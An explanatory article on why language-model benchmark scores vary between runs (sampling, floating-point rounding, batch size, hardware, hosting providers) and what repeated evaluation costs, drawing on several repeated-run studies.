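# Run-to-run variation and compute cost in language-model benchmark results

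## What a benchmark score is and how it is produced

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers and buyers compare these models mainly by their scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers or some other agreed way of marking, and the score is usually the percentage that the model gets right. Some benchmarks consist of mathematics problems or multiple-choice science questions, while in others the model has to repair software or finish a piece of office work.

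Leaderboards and research papers tend to report a single benchmark score for each model. But a model tested twice on the same benchmark often gets two different scores, because the software running it usually picks words partly at random. Evaluators can measure this variation by repeating the test. Each complete pass over the questions, called a run, uses computing time or money, so how far a score can be trusted depends partly on how much was spent on testing.

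### From question to grade

Most evaluation programs work in much the same way. *Concepts & Architecture*, part of the manual for the widely used open-source program lm-evaluation-harness, describes the stages from the raw dataset to the final average. One question from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, can illustrate these stages. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) gave all 30 problems from the 2026 contest to several commercial models and recorded their responses and the cost.

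The software first wraps the problem in a prompt, the text that the model receives. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the sample configuration in lm-evaluation-harness' *Your first task* only puts "Question:" before the problem and "Answer:" after it. A tokenizer then cuts the prompt into tokens, which are numerical codes for words and pieces of words. The model uses these to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a stop signal or reaches a length limit.

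The model's response is free text, perhaps several paragraphs of algebra with a number at the end. The evaluator needs only the number, so the program applies an extraction rule. Moon's rule took the last place where the response had the form "Answer: N", and did not fall back on an earlier answer that looked valid if the last one was malformed. Such choices affect the score. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), scores a wrong answer, a missing answer pattern and an empty reply all as 0, so a zero may result from a mathematical error or only a formatting error. The lm-evaluation-harness documentation includes a GSM8K example in which the program generates 64 responses per problem and scores the same responses in three ways.

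The program compares the extracted answer with the correct one and records 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The average of these grades is the accuracy. In Moon's test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra got 28 of the 30 problems right, an accuracy of 93.3%, and each problem was worth 3.3 percentage points. When answers are longer or more open-ended, a second language model often grades them.

On multiple-choice benchmarks, the software can skip the written answer and choose the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. This choice involves no randomness. Most current benchmarks need written answers, however, and for those the way the software picks tokens matters a good deal.

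### Temperature, seeds and long answers

Suppose that at some point in an answer the model gives "seven" a probability of 60%, "eight" 30% and "nine" 10%. If the software samples from these probabilities, it picks "seven" about six times in ten. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities less or more even before the software picks. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the three probabilities become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%.

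At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead always takes the most probable token, as Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* explains. Engineers call this greedy decoding. In theory it gives the same answer every time, but commercial services still return varying answers at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* discusses this variation.

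A computer calculates the random draws used to generate a model's answer from a starting number, the random seed, and the same seed produces the same sequence of draws. vLLM, an open-source program for running models on one's own machines, lets the user set the seed, so evaluators can repeat a test and change nothing else. *Jais 3* (2026) reports running each of its Arabic-centred models three times on every benchmark with identical prompts and settings, changing only the seed. Users of commercial services mostly can't do this. According to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of how stable reasoning scores are, most providers either offer no seed control or do not keep results identical when their infrastructure changes.

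Many evaluators do not set the temperature to zero, even though doing so would remove most of the variation. Artificial Analysis, which runs a well-known leaderboard, tests ordinary models at temperature 0 but reasoning models at 0.6, unless the developer recommends another value, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The Jais 3 team also used the developers' recommended settings for the models it tested, and most of those settings called for sampling.

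This matters most for reasoning models, because they write so much. Their developers train them to work through a problem at length before giving a final answer, which raises accuracy, particularly on mathematics and programming. Providers often hide this working from the user but still charge for it. In Moon's test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, set to high effort, typically generated about 3,400 tokens of hidden working for an answer of at most three digits. Typical answers in *Reasoning Shift* (2026) were 5,000 to 30,000 tokens long. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which covered 20 model configurations on competition mathematics, reports an average of 15,434 tokens per question, almost all of them output rather than prompt. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, switching on extended thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, multiplied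 its output by 10 to 20.

Each token a model generates takes another step of computation. With sampling, each token is also a random draw, so two attempts at the same question can diverge at any token. Longer answers therefore use more compute and leave more room for chance.

### Mean, standard deviation and standard error

A toy benchmark of five questions can illustrate the statistics that evaluators use. We can treat each question as a weighted coin that lands on right or wrong. In one run the model gets four right and one wrong, so the grades are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. Their mean, the sum divided by the count, is 0.8, or 80%.

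The standard deviation measures how far individual values typically lie from their mean. Squaring each grade's distance from 0.8 and adding the squares gives 0.8. Dividing that by one less than the number of grades gives 0.8 / 4 = 0.2, and the square root of 0.2 is about 0.45. The standard deviation is large because every grade is either 0 or 1, so none can be near 0.8.

The standard error measures the uncertainty of the mean. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent values, here 0.45 / √5, or about 0.2. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a "question universe", an imagined, very large pool of similar questions. Other sets of five from the same pool would give other averages, which would typically miss the pool's true average by about 0.2.

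A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. A 95% interval is usually calculated as the mean plus and minus 1.96 standard errors. Here that gives 0.41 to 1.19, and an accuracy of 119% is impossible. The calculation relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent values follow a bell curve, and five values are too few for that. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that it is unsafe below a few hundred questions. Methods made for right-or-wrong grades avoid impossible values. Moon had a real case of four correct out of five, from a small side test of an older model, and an exact method gave a 95% interval of 28.4% to 99.5%, which is too wide to tell us much about the model. The 95% means that if evaluators repeated the whole study many times, about 95% of the intervals they built would contain the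 true value, not that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it.

Suppose the model answers the same five questions five times instead of once, with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8. The mean is again 0.8. The standard deviation across runs is 0.14, and the standard error of the mean over runs is 0.14 / √5, or about 0.06. The standard deviation measures how much individual runs vary, so it indicates where one more run might land. A sixth score of 0.6 or 1.0 would be no surprise. The standard error measures how precisely the five runs estimate the model's average on these questions. Twenty runs with the same scatter would still have a standard deviation of about 0.14, but the standard error would fall to about 0.03. If a table gives "80 ± 6" without saying what the 6 is, readers can't tell which of the two they have.

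Repeating the test yields more answers to the same five questions but no new questions. The standard error of 0.06 therefore reflects uncertainty about accuracy on this one benchmark, whereas the earlier 0.2 reflects uncertainty about accuracy on questions of this kind in general. A single published percentage can stand for either accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls them benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy and advises evaluators to say which one they mean.

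### Local and hosted inference

Engineers call the running of a trained model inference, and an evaluator can arrange it in two ways.

In local inference, the evaluator runs the model on hardware they own or rent. This is possible only if the developer has released the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. Compute is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour. The tests in *Don't Pass@k* used 7,445 GPU-hours to produce 192,000 answers, or about 140 seconds of processor time per answer.

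Hosted inference means sending each question over the internet to a provider's programming interface, or API, and paying per token. It is the only way to run closed models such as Claude and GPT. Providers usually charge separate prices for input tokens, which the evaluator sends, and output tokens, which the model writes. *Reasoning Shift* lists $0.60 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model. At those prices, a 10,000-token answer costs two and a half cents, and one run of answers that long over the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a hard science benchmark, costs about $5. The same project paid roughly $180 for a GPQA Diamond run covering all the models it tested through an API, and its other analyses used up to 1,000 GPU-hours on local machines, which can't be added to the API cost without a price per GPU-hour.

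Speed also has two measures, latency and throughput. Latency is the time from sending a request to receiving the complete answer, which Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* calls end-to-end response time. In Moon's sample, the median request to Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort took 16.7 seconds, while one request to the larger Claude Fable 5 took about eight minutes. Throughput is the number of tokens a system produces per second across all the requests it is handling. A machine that works on hundreds of questions at once can have high throughput even if each answer arrives slowly. Throughput usually matters more for a benchmark with thousands of questions.

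Throughput also links the two kinds of bill. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) calculate that an eight-GPU server costs $0.00633 per second over five years. The server produced 44,400 tokens per second with one large Qwen model, so a million tokens cost about 14 cents. The three work for Lenovo, which sells such servers, and their figure assumes that the machine is kept busy.

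### One number per model

Most published tables give one accuracy per model, so a reader cannot tell how much the score would change on a second run or what the run cost. Even careful evaluators often run a benchmark only once. Artificial Analysis does so for four of the nine benchmarks in its main index, and repeats the others three or five times. Run-to-run variation matters most when models have similar scores. *ReasonBENCH* ran each configuration 30 times, and the best model beat its nearest rival in only 88% of pairings of their runs, so testing each model once would have failed to show the better model ahead about one time in eight.

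Cost can vary just as much, sometimes on the same question. Moon asked Claude Sonnet 5 each AIME problem five times at high effort. On problem 11, which Moon chose afterwards as an illustration, the model gave quick wrong answers that cost less than a tenth of a cent each, and one correct answer that took long reasoning and cost 39 cents. An evaluator who asked only once would have recorded either a cheap wrong answer or the expensive correct one.

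## Why the same model gives different answers on different runs

Random sampling probably explains most of the difference between Claude's low-compute wrong answers and its high-compute correct one on problem 11. But models also give different answers at temperature zero, when the software makes no random draws. Those differences start with how computers round numbers, and they depend on how busy a server is, which GPUs it uses and which company runs it.

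### Random sampling

A language model's input at each step includes the text it has already written, so one different token changes the input to every later step. Two attempts at a geometry problem might match word for word until one continues with "coordinates" and the other with "similar triangles". From there they follow different methods, which can lead to different errors.

Two long answers to the same prompt almost always diverge at some point. If two runs had a 99% chance of drawing the same token at every step, the chance that they still matched would be 37% after 100 tokens and about 0.004% after 1,000. Reasoning models often write 10,000 tokens. Atil and colleagues found that outputs become less consistent as they get longer (cited in Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*).

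Answers that differ in wording can still get the same grade, since several lines of reasoning can end at the same number. Most of the variation in a score comes from questions that the model solves on some attempts and not on others, rather than from those it nearly always or never solves. A lower temperature usually reduces this variation, but some remains even at a temperature of zero. Anthropic's guide to evaluation statistics advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variation.

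### Rounding

Computers store most of the numbers in a language model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Horace He of Thinking Machines, an AI company, gives the example of a format that keeps three digits, in which 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250 instead of 1253.4.

Rounding makes the order of addition matter. Suppose we add 1230, 4 and 4, rounding each result to three significant digits. Adding the first 4 to 1230 gives 1234, which rounds to 1230, and the second 4 is lost in the same way, so the total is 1230. If we add the two 4s first, we get 8, and 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240.

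Computers round the result of each addition to a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Horace He took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, with absolute values from a ten-billionth to 1, and added them in 10,000 random orders. He got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero. A language model adds up thousands of products for nearly every number it computes.

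Errors this small can change an answer only where the two most likely tokens are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model on one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% as the next word in its reasoning. On another set-up it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead and the rest of the answer diverged.

Near-ties between the top two candidate tokens are rare, but a long answer can contain many of them. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap between the top two candidates at 2.6 million points in the output of three small models. One token was clearly the most likely at most points, but at about 1% of them the leading token was no more than about 10% likelier than the runner-up. At that rate, an answer of 10,000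 tokens would contain about a hundred such points.

### Batch size

Rounding errors cause variation between runs only if the order of addition changes, because a computer that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same errors every time. According to Thinking Machines, the order on most servers depends on how many other requests are being processed at the same time.

A GPU contains many small processors, called cores, and is efficient only when most of them are busy. A server therefore groups its current requests into a batch and computes the next token for all of them together. Requests join and leave the batch between tokens. The same question might share the GPU with three others at a quiet moment and with sixty an hour later.

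Most of the work consists of multiplying large matrices, and every number in the result is a long sum. The software library that does the multiplication divides the work among the cores according to the size of the matrices, which depends on the batch size. With a large batch there are plenty of separate sums, so each core can compute whole sums. With a small batch this would leave some cores idle, so the library may split each sum across several cores and add the subtotals. Both methods give the same result in exact arithmetic, but their results can differ in floating-point arithmetic, as when we added the two 4s first.

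He showed this with a few lines of code. He multiplied one row of a matrix alone, then together with 2,047 other rows, and got different numbers for that row. Repeating either calculation gave the same result each time. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, changed the neighbouring requests in many tests and found that their number affected the results but their content did not.

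Servers may also process a long prompt in pieces, or reuse stored work from an earlier request that began with the same text, with a similar effect. Suppose the software adds numbers in blocks of 32 and needs to process 128 tokens. Processing them all at once takes four full blocks. If 80 are already stored, the software may use three blocks for those and two for the remaining 48, which leaves two blocks partly empty and changes the order of addition. *Vosti* (2026) adds speculative decoding, in which the server guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them together. It concludes that fixing the arithmetic isn't enough if the rest of the server still passes it inputs of varying shapes.

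Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen model at temperature zero and collected 1,000 tokens each time. He got 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which led up to Feynman's birthplace. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The other differences appeared later. When he replaced the matrix code with batch-invariant versions, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

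The invariant code was slower in a separate test on one GPU with a smaller Qwen model. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than ordinary vLLM.

Later work has tried to reduce this slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant versions of three common operations take 2.12 to 5.61 times as long as the standard ones. Its system keeps the standard code and pads every batch to a fixed maximum size while generating, so that the library always receives the same shape. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that each token needs the same order of addition on every run, but that different tokens can use different orders. Its system runs at full speed, checks its output against a fixed-shape repeat and rolls back when the two disagree. According to Cankaya, the Chinese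 company DeepSeek claims that its batch-invariant code for the V4 models slows them very little. If that holds elsewhere, the slowdown may no longer be a reason to accept the variation.

### Hardware and number formats

The size of the rounding errors depends on the number format. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, while FP16 and BF16 use 16. Most people run models in a 16-bit format because it takes half the memory. BF16 can represent a very wide range of values but keeps few digits. The next BF16 number after 1 is about 1.0078, so anything in between rounds to one of the two. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just over half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1 both times. In FP32 both orders give the same result.

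To measure the effect on benchmark scores, the team ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups: every combination of two types of GPU (Nvidia's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Two of the models were reasoning models, and all four had seven or eight billion weights. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, for 30 AIME problems from 2024 and for MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

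| Model | BF16, AIME | BF16, MATH500 | FP16, AIME | FP16, MATH500 | FP32, AIME | FP32, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

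A standard deviation of 9.15 points is about what you would expect between runs from a model with an even chance of solving each of 30 problems (9.1 points), so setting the temperature to zero did not visibly reduce this model's variation in BF16. Twelve scores allow only a rough estimate, but the individual scores also varied widely. On the six set-ups with A100 GPUs, the first model scored between 36.7% and 53.3% in BF16, or 11 to 16 problems out of 30. In FP32 it scored 43.3% on all six.

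In the AIME columns, the reasoning models look far less stable than the ordinary ones, partly because the ordinary models fail nearly every problem. In the team's separate tests with random sampling, the ordinary models solved only about 11% and 4% of the problems, which leaves little room for their scores to vary. The gap is much smaller on MATH500, where all four models solve a fair share. The two groups differ more clearly in answer length. On AIME, typical answer length varied between set-ups with a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens for the two reasoning models, against 100 to 200 for the ordinary ones. The cost of a run, like its score, can therefore change with the hardware.

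FP32 removes nearly all of this variation, but Yuan and colleagues report that it takes twice the memory and twice the time of BF16. They propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before each multiplication. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers still differed between set-ups. The saving is mainly in memory. Cooper and colleagues point out that the GPU still has to read FP32 weights for each multiplication, and reading weights is the bottleneck when a model generates text.

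Cooper's team, at Georgia Tech and the University of California, Merced, also tested the effect of changing only the type of GPU. They ran three models on four benchmarks at temperature zero on an A100, an L40S and an H100, with the same software and a batch size of 32. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of the problems in each of the 12 model-benchmark combinations produced different text on at least two of the GPUs. With LayerCast, the share was above zero in five of the 12 combinations but never exceeded 0.51%.

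Their own method, ReproFuse, goes further by fixing the order of addition and avoiding the GPU's specialised matrix units, whose rounding varies between GPU generations. The output still differed for only one problem in one test, by a single token, and the final answer was the same. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. The team validated it only on Nvidia GPUs.

Besides arithmetic, changes in the prompt can cause different answers. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so when a set of tests ran over two calendar days, the model received slightly different prompts. Outputs diverged in up to 37.6% of cases that would otherwise have matched. The researchers had to hold the date constant before they could measure anything else.

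### Is the GPU itself random?

These researchers agree that rounding is the underlying cause but disagree about what changes the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues write that thread scheduling determines the order, meaning that it depends on which of the GPU's parallel tasks happens to finish first. If so, the same machine could give different results for the same batch, and no precaution would prevent it. Many people give this explanation, and He quotes a sentence from their paper as an example.

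Horace He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same result every time, down to the last bit. The order in which the GPU's cores finish affects a sum only if they add their subtotals to a shared total as they finish, an operation called an atomic add. Some GPU programs do that, but the ones that run a language model normally don't. A server given exactly the same set of requests, he argues, returns the same answers. The answers look random to each user because no user controls the other requests.

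Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran unmodified vLLM and another common program, Hugging Face Transformers, and got bit-for-bit identical results whenever he fixed the type of GPU, the software versions, the number format, the number of GPUs working on each layer and the batch size. GPUs of the same type rented from two companies also gave matching results.

He found one exception. Some models compressed to whole-number formats gave different results on repeated runs, and he traced this to code that used atomic adds. The same Qwen model became repeatable when he switched to a newer version of that code. So Yuan's explanation holds in some cases, but they are uncommon.

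The variation Yuan measured is real whether or not the explanation is correct. Every comparison among the 12 set-ups changed the batch size, the type of GPU or the number of GPUs, and each of these can change the order in which numbers are added, even without any randomness in the hardware. An evaluator who held all three fixed could probably have avoided most of the variation.

Cankaya found that the number format had the largest effect on a model's internal values, followed by the software for attention (the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones), then the type of GPU. Batch size, the number of questions processed together, was among the smaller factors. Moving between two versions of Nvidia's software changed the internal values by 1% to 5%. Batch size also changes during a run, as some answers finish before others. Cooper and colleagues repeated their tests in the BF16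 number format on the same GPU at temperature zero, changing only the random seed, which should have no effect at that temperature. In ten of the 12 tests, 6% to 25% of the paired answers still differed because the questions had been batched differently.

### Hosted services

An evaluator who uses an API can't control any of these settings and can see very few of them. The company running the model may also change it, deliberately or by accident, and the evaluator may never find out.

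Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in how the company served its models in August and September 2025. A routing error initially sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. After an unrelated change to how the company spread its traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users saw much worse results than others. A separate fault sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration, but only at certain batch sizes. Anthropic's own evaluations did not pick up the decline that users were reporting. A benchmark run in those weeks could have mixed answers from healthy and faulty servers, and the results would not have shown which were which.

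The product around a model can also change its answers. In April 2026 Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes in its coding tools. The API was unaffected, so answer quality differed between the two. APIs can also be unreliable, and Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* ranks bugs and instability in the chosen API as the biggest source of evaluation errors, especially for new models.

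The choice of host is another source of variation for open-weight models, since anyone can download the weights and sell access to them. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found 23 providers offering DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models in late 2025. They measured speed, price and reliability rather than the quality of answers, and concluded that customers need to know more about a service than the name of its model.

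In August 2025, Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 AIME problems 32 times at each of several hosts. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports the results. The median score was 93.3% at six hosts, 83.3% at Amazon, 80% at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI, which sells compressed versions of models. Azure had been using an old version of vLLM that ignored the customer's setting for how long the model should reason. It fixed this within days and then also scored 93.3%.

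A year later, Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing such comparisons regularly. It runs the official weights on its own machines as a reference and reports each host's accuracy as a percentage of that reference, averaged over tests of tool use, hard academic questions and long documents. In autumn 2026, its *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed ten of 15 hosts at 97% or above, Together AI at 81% and Google Vertex at 78%. Most hosts of another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched the reference.

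Quantization, storing a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and time, is one likely cause. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's public service for comparing chatbots, warns that some hosts may serve quantized versions without clearly disclosing it. But the listed format alone doesn't predict a host's score. In Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析*, a comparison of hosts for a Chinese open model, DeepInfra and Nebius both list a 4-bit format but score 73% and 100% of the reference, respectively.

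Other settings can lower scores just as much. Artificial Analysis found that some hosts of GLM-5.2 cut answers off before the model had finished reasoning, and the strictest limits reduced scores on hard academic questions to half the reference score or less. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool use, compared with 37% for the reference, because they handled the model's requests to use tools differently.

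Evaluators cause some of the differences themselves. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, investigated complaints about odd benchmark scores and found that wrong sampling settings explained many of them, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Moonshot's API now fixes the temperature at 1.0 when the model is reasoning. The company still found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts, and it published tests that hosts can run. One is AIME, chosen because long answers expose faults that short benchmarks miss.

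Averaging many runs evens out the variation from sampling, which raises some scores and lowers others. It does not correct for a host that cuts off long answers, because that lowers the score on every run. The average of 32 runs on that host would be precise but too low. Detecting the problem requires comparing the host's scores with those from another host or from running the weights on one's own machine.

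### What a fixed seed can do

Fixing the seed repeats the random draws, but the answer can still change if the model's probabilities shift slightly. In the earlier example, the model gave "seven" a probability of 60% and "eight" 30%. A simple way to sample is to draw a number between 0 and 1 and choose "seven" if it is below 0.6. Suppose the seed always produces 0.5995 at this point. If a different batch size lowers the probability of "seven" to 59.9%, the same draw now selects "eight", and the rest of the answer changes.

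Hochlehnert and colleagues point out that a different order of computation can change which random numbers the program draws. *CoRun* notes that outputs for the same prompt can differ even when the seed and every sampling setting are fixed.

Yuan's team tested how far a stable number format helps under random sampling by running AIME 16 times on each of six set-ups at a temperature of 0.7 and averaging the scores. With Qwen2.5-7B, which writes short answers, the average in FP32 was 11.46% on all six, which suggests that the draws repeated perfectly. In BF16 it ranged from 9.38% to 11.25%. With the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the average ranged from 53.1% to 56.3% even in FP32. That model writes thousands of tokens, so a very small difference has many more chances to change which token is chosen.

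Most hosted services don't offer a random seed that works reliably, and even a reliable seed has no effect on routing errors or the host's limit on answer length.

Repeating a run exactly is useful for finding bugs or letting someone else check a result. An evaluator learns little from it about how good the model is, because it reproduces only one of many possible runs. If a fixed seed had produced one of Claude's quick wrong answers to problem 11, every exact repeat would have given that answer.

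## How much scores vary in repeated-run studies

Since 2024, several teams have repeated benchmarks with fresh random draws, running each model three to thirty times. Scores hardly changed between runs on the largest benchmarks but varied by as much as 15 percentage points on the smallest.

### Small mathematics benchmarks

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion weights. They ran each model 20 times at a temperature of 0.8, changing only the random seed. The questions were the 30 AIME problems from 2024, 40 problems from another American school contest (AMC) and the 500 problems of MATH500. A model's score varied between seeds by up to 15 points on AIME and up to 13 on AMC.

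The team describes the variation as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but the larger figures are probably gaps between high and low runs. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, chance alone gives a standard deviation of at most about 9.1 points. In the team's results table, no model's standard deviation over ten runs of that test exceeds 8.9 points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the small model on which many of the others build, averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8, so a typical run solved between seven and ten problems. On MATH500 it averaged 84.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 over three runs.

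The researchers then ran the same models on five computing clusters with different GPUs. On AIME, one model's average score differed by up to 8 points between clusters and another's by up to 6. Part of that difference is probably sampling noise that remained after averaging. If each cluster's figure was an average of ten runs, as in most of the study, it would have a standard error of nearly 2 points, and the best and worst of five such averages would typically differ by about 4 points from noise alone. The rest is consistent with the hardware effects that Yuan and colleagues measured at temperature zero.

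DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% on AIME with each of two evaluation programs, while S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. These scores are averages of only three runs, so chance could account for much of the gap.

The study focused mainly on a wave of papers from early 2025 that reported better mathematics scores from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Many of these papers used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B as their starting model. Hochlehnert's team retested the resulting models under one set-up, using the best settings for each model and ten runs each on the small benchmarks.

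| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 ± 0.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

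The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs. Developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points for the three Open-RS models, but the repeated runs showed almost no gain. FastCuRL improved much more on the 2024 problems than on the newer ones, which the team takes as a sign of overfitting to familiar benchmarks. Only DeepScaleR improved reliably across the benchmarks.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also plot the new models' improvements against repeated runs of the starting model, and all the improvements fall within the range of those runs. A single run therefore could not have distinguished the new models from the starting model. Some of the new models may still be better. The starting model can match DeepScaleR's average of 37.0% on a lucky run, but DeepScaleR leads by 8.3 points when both are averaged over ten runs, which is about three times the standard error of the difference.

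Too few runs can't fully explain the Open-RS result either. Its developers had averaged 32 runs, according to the team's list of published set-ups, which should be enough to estimate an AIME average to within about a point. Something else must have differed, perhaps the hardware, the sampling settings or how the developers tested the starting model. Others on the list had averaged 64 runs, and two groups had used a single run at temperature zero.

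### Settings meant to be deterministic

The earliest of these studies, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024), tested five models of that period, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, on eight multiple-choice tasks with 100 to 282 questions each. Each model ran each task ten times with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed, settings meant to make results repeatable. On some tasks, the best and worst runs still differed by 5 to 15 points.

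The same team gives a much larger figure, a gap of up to 70 points between the best and worst "possible" performance. The researchers calculated both scores question by question. For the best possible score, a question counts as correct if the model got it right in any of the ten runs. For the worst, the model had to get it right in all ten. On 100 college mathematics questions, GPT-4o got 88% right at least once and 44% right every time. No run needs to have scored 88% or 44%, and the median was 69%. The 44-point difference is the share of questions that the model got right in some runs and wrong in others. For Mixtral, an open model, that share was 72%. On a navigation task, GPT-4o varied little, with 98.8% right at least once and 98.4% right every time.

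Most of these changes cancel out in the total score. In any one run, the model gets some of the unstable questions right and others wrong, so nearly half the questions can be unstable while the overall score varies by 15 points or less.

Atil's team had no control over the commercial services that ran the models. When they ran the smaller Llama 3 model on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, the results were identical every time. This fits the explanation that batching on busy servers causes the variation.

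Later studies got different results on temperature, but they also used different setups. Hochlehnert and colleagues sampled plain answers on their own machines and found that raising the temperature made scores less stable but increased peak scores. *ReasonBENCH* compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 using GPT-4.1 Nano through a commercial API, inside search procedures that call the model many times. It found that scores varied as much at 0 as at 0.7, and sometimes more. One of those procedures makes random choices of its own, which a temperature of zero does not remove. Lowering the temperature seems to add very little stability in a test like that.

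### Thirty runs of models and strategies

*ReasonBENCH* ran each configuration 30 times on six tasks with 50 to 109 questions. It compared 12 models and, separately, ten strategies for getting an answer from a model. Some strategies only ask for step-by-step reasoning, while others collect several attempts and vote, or search through many partial solutions.

On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, the best strategy beat the second-best in 77% of pairings of their runs, and the best model beat the second-best model in 88%. The standard deviation across runs was 4 points or more in 19 of roughly 120 combinations of a task with a model or strategy.

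In three pairs of models, each from the same family, such as GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini, the larger model scored higher and its scores varied less between runs. Across ten runs at each setting, higher reasoning effort reliably increased the number of output tokens but did not reduce the variation, and the differences in quality were too small to separate from chance.

Cost also varied between runs, though much less for strategies than for models. A run typically cost within 1% of the average for the strategy that collects several answers and votes, and within about 10% for one that looks up information step by step. For models, the typical deviation from the average was between 58% and 125%.

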